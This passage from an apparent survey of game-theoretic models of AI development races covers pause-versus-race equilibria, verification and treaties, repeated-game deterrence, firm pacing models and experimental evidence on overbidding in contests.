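The result depends heavily on W, and reasonable people could disagree widely about its value. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation with China should be possible on their estimates. One commenter replied that somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If that made winning as good as doom is bad, the crossover would rise back to 50%. The post's author answered that government officials mostly don't think this way, though heads of labs might. Governments would sign any treaty with China, so the lab leaders' estimates are only indirect evidence.

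### When one side is ahead

The games so far treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI fully safe, or races, in which case its AI is safe with probability s. They set s at 0.85, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both states C. (W is now the winner's advantage, which plays the part that enmity plays in Armstrong and colleagues' model.)

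Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures uncertainty. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.12, which raises an even chance of winning to 68%.

If two states are equal and W = 1, the loser gets nothing, and each state expects a payoff of ½ when both pause. A state that races alone expects 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which equals ½ when C is about 0.76. If C is higher, pausing is the better reply to a pause.

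If v is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the general thresholds are

- against a rival that pauses: C = W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − v)/(1 − s) − 1;
- against a rival that races: C = sW(e^B − 1)(1 − v)/(1 − s) − 1.

With two states, that makes four thresholds. A state prefers to pause when the cost of disaster is above these levels:

| | Equal states | Leader, 80% likely to win | Laggard, 20% likely to win |
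|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 0.76 | −0.30 | 1.81 |
| If the rival races | 2.16 | 0.27 | 4.06 |

For equal states, racing is the only equilibrium when C is below 0.76, a case Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16, racing and pausing are both equilibria (Trust), and above 2.16 pausing is the only equilibrium (Safe Harmony). Fudenberg and Koh find the same order of cases as the hazard rises in their race between two firms.

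Inequality between the players adds a fourth world, Subversion. If C = 1 and the leader would win 80% of the time under a mutual pause, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a disaster. The laggard races whatever the leader does, so its chance of winning rises from 20% to 35%, and the chance of disaster is about 5%. Compared with a mutual pause, the leader's payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the laggard's rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

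Neither of the usual remedies fits this case well. Assurance wouldn't help, since the laggard already knows that the leader will pause. The leader loses five times as much as the laggard gains, so it could afford to pay the laggard to pause. Sharing the prize would also work, because the laggard would pause of its own accord if W were below about 0.71.

With these values of s and σ, the Trust world disappears once the leader is more than 64% likely to win. Above that threshold, as C rises, the states go from both racing, to only the laggard racing, to both pausing, and they never have two equilibria to choose between.

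Greater certainty about who will win makes restraint harder. For equal states, setting σ to 0.1 raises the thresholds from 0.76 and 2.16 to 1.59 and 8.86. Reducing W to 0.7 then lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91.

Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their formulas one of the two states still safely builds superintelligence when both pause. This makes cheating less tempting than it would be under a real ban, because a lone racer can lose to a rival that is still building. Suppose a lone racer always won and a mutual pause was still worth ½ to each of two equal states. The first threshold would then be 2.33 instead of 0.76. The second would vanish, because a state that paused against a racer would give up any chance of winning without reducing the danger. Both racing would then be an equilibrium for every value of the cost, as in the LessWrong post.

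Differences in what restraint preserves also explain why Roussel and colleagues appear to contradict Katzke and Futerman. If a state considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction, then W = 1 and C = 0, and the first model gives a prisoner's dilemma for equal states. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption but get a coordination game, because under their treaty nobody builds superintelligence, so neither state dominates the other.

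### Which of two equilibria to expect

Even if a race is a coordination game, the players may not coordinate on restraint. In the running game with c = 25, each country gets 60 if both stay on Baseline and 35 if both accelerate. But a country that stays on Baseline, expecting its rival to do the same, gets 19 if the rival accelerates.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to weigh this in 1988. In a symmetric game with two choices and two equilibria in which both players choose the same thing, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose choice has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either. Baseline's expected payoff is (60 + 19)/2 = 39.5, and Accelerated's is (51 + 35)/2 = 43. Mutual acceleration is therefore risk-dominant because accelerating is the safer choice, even though mutual Baseline is better for both countries.

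In general, staying on Baseline gains c − k if the rival does the same and loses k if it doesn't. Baseline is therefore the better choice when the chance that the rival is on Baseline exceeds k/c, and mutual Baseline is risk-dominant only when c is more than 2k. With k = 16:

| Shared cost c | 16 | 20 | 25 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to stay on Baseline | 100% | 80% | 64% | 50% | 25% |

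Between 16 and 32, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but two countries that know nothing about each other's intentions would still have reason to accelerate. In Roussel and colleagues' model with σ = 0.2, the corresponding range of costs for two equal states is 0.76 to about 1.21.

The more a side fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose the LessWrong game has a 20% chance of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure. Ash's worry about being at a rival's mercy therefore can't make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the good equilibrium, where both sides pause, much harder to reach.

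Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support a treaty, because restraint is so much better than a race. With their illustrative payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% confident that its rival will hold back. But in another example in the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. The confidence a state needs depends on how much it loses by being wrong about its rival compared with what it gains by being right, and a large difference between the two equilibria doesn't determine that.

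### What talks and inspections can change

With c = 10, neither promises nor inspections help by themselves, because a country that is certain its rival is on Baseline still gains 6 by accelerating.

Inspections become useful in a dilemma when violators face a consequence for being caught. If that consequence were a fee of 10, mutual Baseline would become an equilibrium once inspectors caught at least 60% of violations. The threat of racing later can replace the fee. Other remedies reduce what a lone racer can gain. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, which would use the bad outcome of Root's first game as a deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this deterrence would last, since better algorithms may one day make the big, visible data centres unnecessary.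 If projects become hard to sabotage by stealth, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

With c = 25, information is enough to keep a country on Baseline. Suppose the country initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be on Baseline or accelerating, and inspections never raise a false alarm. If inspections catch 44% of violations, a clean report raises the country's confidence that its rival is on Baseline from 50% to 64%, the level it needs to stay on Baseline itself. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, as Katzke and Futerman note, but it works here because neither side wants to cheat if the other isn't cheating.

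Talks are of limited help even in a coordination game. A country on Baseline wants its rival on Baseline, but so does a country that plans to accelerate, since it gets 51 if the rival stays on Baseline and 35 if the rival doesn't. Both countries would give the same assurances, so the assurances don't show which one plans to accelerate. The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990 to the idea that an agreement to play an equilibrium is self-enforcing. Talks can still settle which equilibrium the two sides aim for and what the inspectors may look at.

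Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets as well. Drawing on this work, Katzke and Futerman think AI in general would have this problem, because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They think superintelligence might avoid it, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many smaller sites or do it with far less computing power.

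Even perfect monitoring can't deter a breakout if the other side wouldn't respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which a cooperative pause of 36 months carries a 2.3% risk of disaster, and a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so its rival has nothing to fear from being caught. (The leader in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world is in the same position.) After about six months of safety research, the risk from racing would be low enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, but a little after ten months the agreement can no longer be sustained at the assumed cost of monitoring.

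### When the two sides judge the danger differently

All of these calculations use the players' own estimates of the danger. In the running game, mutual Baseline stops being an equilibrium if either country puts c below 16. The same thing happens in the LessWrong game if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and one side puts the chance of doom at 15% while the other puts it at 5%. The less worried side builds, and the more worried side then prefers to build too.

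The outcome can differ when pausing while the rival races reduces the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model with equal states, a state that estimates the cost of disaster at 3 pauses even though its rival, which estimates it at 0.5, races. They leave differing beliefs to future work, but their thresholds give this result if each state knows the other's estimate.

Governments may not know each other's estimates. Suppose each country in the running game is worried (c = 25) with some probability and otherwise unworried (c = 10), and knows only its own view. Unworried countries always accelerate. A worried country stays on Baseline only if its rival is at least 64% likely to be worried too. If that probability is 60%, both countries are worried 36% of the time, and they still accelerate, although each would have stayed on Baseline if it had known the other was worried.

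A government couldn't convince the other country that it was worried just by saying so, because an unworried country also gains by passing for a worried one (66 instead of 50). It would have to do something it wouldn't be willing to do if it weren't worried, such as accepting a damaging delay to its own programme.

Shared evidence about the danger can do more than inspections. In Abraham and colleagues' account, cooperation depends on countries agreeing that the risks exceed the first-mover advantage. If the unworried country's estimate rose from 10 to above 16, the dilemma would become a coordination game without any fee or treaty. If the evidence were reassuring instead, a worried country would start to race.

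Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. These show that concern spread, but not how officials in Washington or Beijing weigh a disaster against losing the race, which is what C measures. Some of the policy they cite has also been reversed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results with the government.

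## Races played over time

Governments and companies revise their plans during a race, and each side can react to what it has seen the other do. A pure strategy must therefore specify a move for every *history*, meaning every sequence of moves that could have happened so far.

Suppose country 1 in the running game chooses first, and country 2 sees that choice before making its own. Country 1 still has two pure strategies, but country 2 has four, because each of its strategies must specify one response to Baseline and one to Accelerated. If the countries instead chose simultaneously in each of three rounds and saw every result, each strategy would have to specify a choice for 21 possible histories, so each country would have about two million pure strategies.

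Nash equilibrium is too permissive for these games because it allows threats that a country wouldn't carry out. Suppose c = 25 and country 2's strategy is to accelerate whatever country 1 does. Country 1 then does best to accelerate too, which gives it 35 instead of 19, and the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium. But if country 1 chose Baseline, country 2 would get 60 by choosing Baseline too and only 51 by carrying out its threat to accelerate.

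In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the players' rules are best responses to each other after every possible history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the rules. This requirement excludes empty threats. In this example, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has both countries on Baseline, because country 1 knows that country 2 will match its choice. Moving in turn therefore solves the coordination problem when c = 25, but it doesn't help when c = 10, because country 2 then accelerates after either choice.

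A *Markov strategy* depends only on the current state of the race, such as how far each player has got. A *Markov-perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy. Players can then respond to a rival's lead but can't punish the rival for past behaviour.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in most early work on patent races, firms committed to a timetable of spending in advance, so they could not react to events during the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let the players react and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) shows that when progress also depends on luck, the leader makes more effort than the discouraged laggard, and both efforts rise as the gap narrows.

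### The RAND race in rounds

If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they defect in every round. They defect in the last round because no later round follows in which they could be punished. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end, patient players can cooperate because each fears the other's future retaliation.

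Abraham and colleagues adapt this idea to AGI, which arrives only once and ends the game. In each round, both countries choose Baseline or Accelerated. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot race. With probability p, it doesn't, and they collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress before playing another round. The interim return is C for each country if both choose Baseline and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and its rival gets E.

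Suppose first that each country picks one speed and keeps it until AGI arrives. The average number of rounds without AGI is p/(1 − p), which is nine when p = 0.9 and one when p = 0.5. A country that accelerates alone gains k − c when AGI arrives, and its interim return changes by F − C in every round before that. Mutual Baseline is therefore stable if

(k − c)(1 − p)/p < C − F.

With k = 16 and c = 10, the gain at the end is 6. To outweigh this gain, C must exceed F by more than about 0.67 if p = 0.9 and by more than 6 if p = 0.5.

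This condition requires a careful country to earn more from its AI in the meantime than a lone accelerator would. The opposite seems at least as likely, since the faster developer will often have better products. If F is larger than C, repetition makes restraint harder. For example, with c = 25 and p = 0.9, mutual Baseline is no longer an equilibrium if a lone accelerator earns more than 1 extra per round.

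Restraint becomes much easier if the countries can react to each other. Under a *grim trigger* strategy, a country stays on Baseline until somebody accelerates, and then accelerates in every later round. If both countries use this strategy, neither gains by breaking the agreement when

c + (C − D)·p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)k + p(F − D).

If all the interim returns are equal, this reduces to c > (1 − p)k. A country that cheats gets a one-round head start, which is worth 16 if AGI arrives in that round and nothing otherwise, or 1.6 on average when p = 0.9. Both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the country that cheated is certain to bear the shared cost of 10. On average, it ends up with 51.6 instead of 60. Restraint is therefore possible even in the prisoner's dilemma with c = 10, as long as p is above 0.375. The threat is credible because accelerating is the best response to a rival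 that will always accelerate.

The table shows how much difference the threat makes when k = 16, c = 10 and D = C.

| Chance of no AGI in a round (p) | Speeds fixed until AGI arrives | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | C must exceed F by 0.67 | F can exceed C by up to 9.3 |
| 0.5 | C must exceed F by 6 | F can exceed C by up to 4 |
| 0.3 | C must exceed F by 14 | C must exceed F by 4 |

When AGI is a long way off, the interim returns outweigh everything else. Abraham and colleagues show that for p close enough to 1, the grim trigger works if C is larger than D. If D is larger, because a race gives both countries better products for many years, the threat of a race no longer deters them from racing. With p = 0.9 and F = D, the threat fails once D exceeds C by about 0.93.

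The threat also depends on how quickly the rival detects cheating. With equal interim returns and p = 0.9, a player that can accelerate alone for nine rounds before its rival responds still loses by cheating. With ten rounds, the head start is worth 10.4, more than the shared cost.

Another weakness is that p is constant, so the chance of AGI arriving in a given round doesn't rise with time or with the countries' speed. Suppose instead that both countries know AGI will have a 70% chance of arriving in each round from the tenth on. The grim trigger fails from then on, so both will accelerate in round ten whatever has happened before. They therefore have no future restraint to protect in round nine, and they accelerate then too. The agreement unravels back to the first round, as it does when the number of rounds is known. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing p to future work.

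### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two AI firms change speed at any moment. The state of their race is given by the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that current safety research can handle. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 and 1, and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.

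A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. During that time it can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't make an existing model safe, so the danger lasts until the threshold rises to the firm's level.

The paper compares two pairs of Markov strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level at the threshold keep to the safe speed, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

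To compare the two profiles, Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the *effective hazard* h. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. With profits of e^(αa − βb), as before, and a discount rate of r, each firm's payoff per unit of current profit is

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace;
- 1/(r − (α − β) + h) if both race.

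In the paper's example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, if the unit of time is a decade, the firms discount the future at 30% a year. Their profits grow at 10% a year if both race and at 5% if both pace.

| Effective hazard | Rate per year | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.40 | 0.435 | racing |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.345 | both |
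| 1.2 | 12% | 0.40 | 0.313 | pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. This is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together, 5% a year. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing. An agreement to pace couldn't last, because a firm that starts level and races forever gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Its own speed determines the danger, and a slower rival only raises its profits.

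The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1. This is the extra growth, 10% a year, that a firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival's speed doesn't change. Between the cutoffs, whether a firm gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does later. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. It gets 0.345 by racing. If it paces until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and 0.370 if the rival then paces too.

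When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that will never slow down, so the racing profile is not subgame perfect. Two level firms that both race are still in a Nash equilibrium at any hazard, because a rival that races will push the frontier just as far alone. A firm that slows down therefore gives up profit without reducing the danger.

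Level firms that start too far above the threshold race forever, even under the pacing rules, because waiting for safety to catch up isn't worth it to them. With a constant hazard of 9% a year above the threshold, this happens when safety would need more than about 15 months to catch up.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. When safety advances quickly, firms that race are only slightly above the threshold, so racing is also less dangerous.

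### When pacing is not the joint maximum

At low hazards, both firms get higher payoffs if both race than if both pace. With a constant hazard of 4% a year, each gets 0.417 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, even though racing carries a 33% chance of disaster within ten years and disaster is eventually certain. Racing gives the higher payoff because the firms discount at 30% a year and count only their own lost profits.

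Pacing can also fail to maximize the joint payoff because the profit formula rewards a lead. If the discount rate is lowered to r = 2 and both firms pace, each gets 0.667, for a joint payoff of 1.333. If one paces and the other stops developing for good, the active firm gets 1 and the other gets 0.4, for a joint payoff of 1.4 and still no risk of disaster. The firm that stops would want at least 0.267 in compensation, which the active firm could pay out of its gain of 0.333.

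Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms can sometimes do better than by pacing, without any such payment, if they take turns developing. Each firm lets the other go ahead because its own turn will come. The proof requires that the hazard lie between the two cutoffs and that a firm's profits during its own turn grow faster than the discount rate and the hazard combined. The example with r = 3 doesn't meet the second condition.

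Grim triggers add less here than in the RAND race. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger that threatens endless racing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. In the model with exponential profits, Markov strategies already sustain pacing under the same condition.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger or become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes the gap.

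For the example above with a constant hazard, their condition gives the longest lag at which the threat of a race still deters cheating:

| Hazard per year | 5.5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag | 5 months | 10 months | 2 years | 6 years |

If the danger is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing, however quickly each would notice the other racing. At 10% a year or more, they can sustain it whatever the lag, because a firm that raced alone would gain nothing even if its rival never noticed. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is just above 5%, where pacing is barely better for the firms than racing.

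This gives firms a selfish reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, to track internal progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a related problem for countries. Slower detection requires more intensive monitoring, because a country that cheats gives less weight to a later penalty, and a disaster may happen before the penalty comes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which hardware helps to check compliance. If the checks are nearly immediate, a country that breaks the agreement can't build much of a lead, and would have perhaps a few hours to complete any decisive move.

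### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead ask how far firms advance before stopping if they can't restart. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both have stopped, while profits continue. Firms may randomise, but if each sees immediately when the other stops, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies always exists.

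The paper proves that, in every equilibrium, the more advanced firm ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it expected its rival's technology to stay at its current level. That expectation is too optimistic while both firms are still advancing, because each counts the market share it would win from the other but ignores the other's advances.

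The upper limit holds because each firm can see when the other stops. A firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival, now facing a competitor that really has stopped for good, will also want to stop. If a firm stopped earlier, its rival would still have a reason to continue alone.

In the paper's leading example, firms compete for shares of a market. With one set of its parameters (β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2, κ = 0.4), the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows from there. The limits are then:

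| | Years of development | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

So even in the most cautious equilibrium, the firms go well past the joint maximum. In the pure equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for this case, both firms stop at the upper limit. With a discount rate of 10%, each firm's expected profit is then 31% below the joint maximum and 27% below what it would have earned if both had stopped at the start.

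These limits rely on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If existing systems remained dangerous, a firm would stop only when further progress added enough new risk. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't make a firm stop, since the firm would face it either way. The upper limit also fails if firms can restart, because threats to resume development can then support other outcomes, including earlier stops.

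### Slow news and rivals that may never stop

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground until the news arrives, and it may lose so much that neither firm ever wants to stop first. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster occurs. If the delay is shorter, both stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. Because each waits for the other, they go past the upper limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

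Fudenberg and Koh work out a case where the hazard is so high that both firms would stop at once if news were immediate. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the constant hazard. With their values (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), and time in years, the delay would have to exceed 15 years. Stopping is so attractive here because a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm per unit of current profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.18. A firm that stops beside a rival that never does gets 0.74, so it risks little by going first.

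The firms may also doubt each other's good sense. In the last part of the paper, each firm is either rational or a type that never stops whatever happens. *Trust* is the probability that a firm gives to its rival being rational. There are three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
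- With high trust, two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever as trust rises.

The positions of the zones depend heavily on the numbers. The formulas give these boundaries when news takes two years on average, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25:

| Discount rate and hazard per year | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 100% | below 9% | 9% to 17% | above 17% |
| 30% and 60% | below 64% | 64% to 90% | above 90% |

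In the higher-hazard case, firms need hardly any trust in their rival's rationality to stop, but in the lower-hazard case, a firm that is 60% sure its rival is rational still races in every equilibrium. The existence of three zones is therefore a more robust result than any particular level of trust.

Faster news can even do harm. With the values in the top row but trust of about 8%, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A firm can then risk continuing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. If news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms can stop again.

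### Deploying at a loss for fear of being second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two sides are developing AGI, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. With probability π the AGI is safe and the winner gets its value V. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss of D. Deployment costs I. If the loser gets nothing from safe AGI, the payoffs are

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the side that deploys first;
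- −(1 − π)D for the other side.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a side is first or second, so it doesn't affect which is better. Being first is better whenever V is above I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

If π = 0.8, D = 200 and I = 10, being first is better than being second when V is above 12.5, but the side that deploys has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 62.5. The values in between make up the suicide region. With V = 50, for instance, the side that deploys expects to lose 10, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 40 if its rival deployed first. A larger D widens the region by raising the upper boundary without changing the lower one.

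The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. The paper states that, unlike the RAND report, it treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". A game in which both sides choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy tests how much depends on that assumption. If both wait, each gets 0. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first incurs the cost.

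| V = 50 | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | **0**, **0** | −40, −10 |
| Deploy | −10, −40 | **−25**, **−25** |

This is a coordination game. Both sides deploying is an equilibrium, but so is both sides waiting, and the suicide region consists of exactly the values of V for which both equilibria exist. The other ranges also correspond to familiar games:

| Value of AGI to the winner | Pure equilibria | Joint maximum |
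|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | both wait | both wait |
| 12.5 to 62.5 | both wait, or both deploy | both wait |
| 62.5 to 112.5 | both deploy | both wait |
| Above 112.5 | both deploy | deployment |

The size of the disaster, D, matters unless a side is certain that its rival will deploy. With V = 50 and D = 200, a side should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. This threshold rises to 77% with D = 400 and 92% with D = 1,000.

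The risk also cancels in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the two firms are level and the rival is sure to race. This model differs from theirs in how the rival reacts to restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, if a firm stops at the upper limit, its rival no longer wants to continue. The same would happen in the suicide region if each side could visibly and permanently give up deployment, because a rival that deployed alone would expect to lose 10.

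The pessimistic assumption is still reasonable for some rivals, who may be unable to see that the other side has stopped or may think their own AGI is much safer than it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find firms racing at a loss, in a model where a firm that drops out can't stop the others. Worse, a side that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. If it puts its rival's chance of safe AGI at 70% and its own at 80%, it expects to lose 60 instead of 40 by letting the rival go first, and this incentive grows with D.

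*Strategic Preemption* predicts that verification will calm the race while neither side can deploy, but not near the end, when a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In its numerical example, being first becomes better than being second at 12.5. Giving the loser 44% of the value of safe AGI would raise that point to 112.5, which is also where deployment starts to raise the joint payoff.

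## How people and language models play race games

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if players work out or learn their best responses. Since the 1980s, economists have tested whether people do this by paying them to compete in laboratory contests and patent races. In 2024 and 2025, researchers had people play a simple AI race, and language models have since played it too.

### Spending above equilibrium

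*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on the Tullock contest. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and in some experiments the players lost money on average.

The excess grows with the number of players. In equilibrium, each of n players spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. One experiment in the survey compared contests of three sizes:

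| Players | Total spending in equilibrium | Excess over equilibrium | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 30% | 65% of the prize |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

With a prize of 100, two players in this experiment would have a joint payoff of 35, compared with 50 in equilibrium. Four players would lose money as a group.

Mistakes explain part of the excess. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 averaged 29.3, and players who could spend only up to 40 averaged 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by choosing at random. Some people also like winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it.

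People seem to overbid less with practice. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2023), a comment on Sheremeta's survey, Chowdhury and Marini reanalysed the same 30 studies and found that overbidding was about 45 percentage points higher in contests that people played only once. They warn that the pooled data fall short of best practice for this kind of analysis, and all the studies come from five Western countries. If the result holds, overbidding could be a serious problem in a race to AGI, because nobody will get to practise.

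Letting contestants talk helps even more. Sheremeta reports that pairs who could communicate usually agreed to spend close to nothing, although each contestant could then have gained by breaking the agreement. In other experiments, pairs often decided the contest with a coin flip, even when the result wasn't binding.

### Leaders and followers in patent races

In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of players chose no effort, low effort or high effort in each round until someone reached a target. In the equilibrium that Kassab and Xie tested, tied players both choose high effort. A player two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader finishes with low effort.

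People roughly followed this pattern, making the most effort when level, less when ahead and least when behind. In equilibrium, players waste nothing when one of them starts ahead. The real pairs did waste something in that case, but less than pairs that started level.

Earlier evidence was less favourable to the theory. In Zizzo's 2002 test of Harris and Vickers's race model, leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind, although the model predicts that they would invest more.

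### The Safe or Unsafe race

These contests leave out the central choice in most AI race models, which is how much safety to give up for speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled that choice as a repeated race in *To regulate or not*. In each round, a team plays Safe, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps (s > 1). The teams share a benefit b every round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete W steps wins a prize B. A team that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned.

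The paper imagines a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more, and asks which behaviour spreads. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the round-by-round benefits. If we ignore those benefits and measure payoffs per round in units of B/(2W), the game is approximately:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

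The factor s appears because Unsafe teams reach the prize in fewer rounds. Two Safe teams do better than two Unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s (0.33 for s = 1.5). But copying favours the risk-dominant choice, and Safe is risk-dominant only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s) (0.78 for the same s). Between those values, Unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all teams played Safe.

In this range, Safe is a best response to Safe only when p is at least 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Below 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. From 0.67 to 0.78, it is a coordination game in which the population settles on the worse equilibrium. The problem range widens when there are more than two teams, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe team that wins.

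In long races, by contrast, safe play can spread even when the teams would earn more by taking risks. The prize is so far off that the benefits in each round matter more. With b = 4 and c = 1, two Safe teams get 1 each per round and two Unsafe teams get 2(1 − p) each, so Unsafe play is better for both when p is below 0.5. But a team can also start with Safe and then copy its rival's last move. If nobody monitors the teams, this strategy is risk-dominant against Unsafe in the model when p is above about 0.25. Safe play therefore spreads and lowers the teams' earnings when p is between about 0.25 and 0.5.

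Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that case. Their measure of welfare includes only the teams in the race, so the advice wouldn't hold if setbacks harmed others enough.

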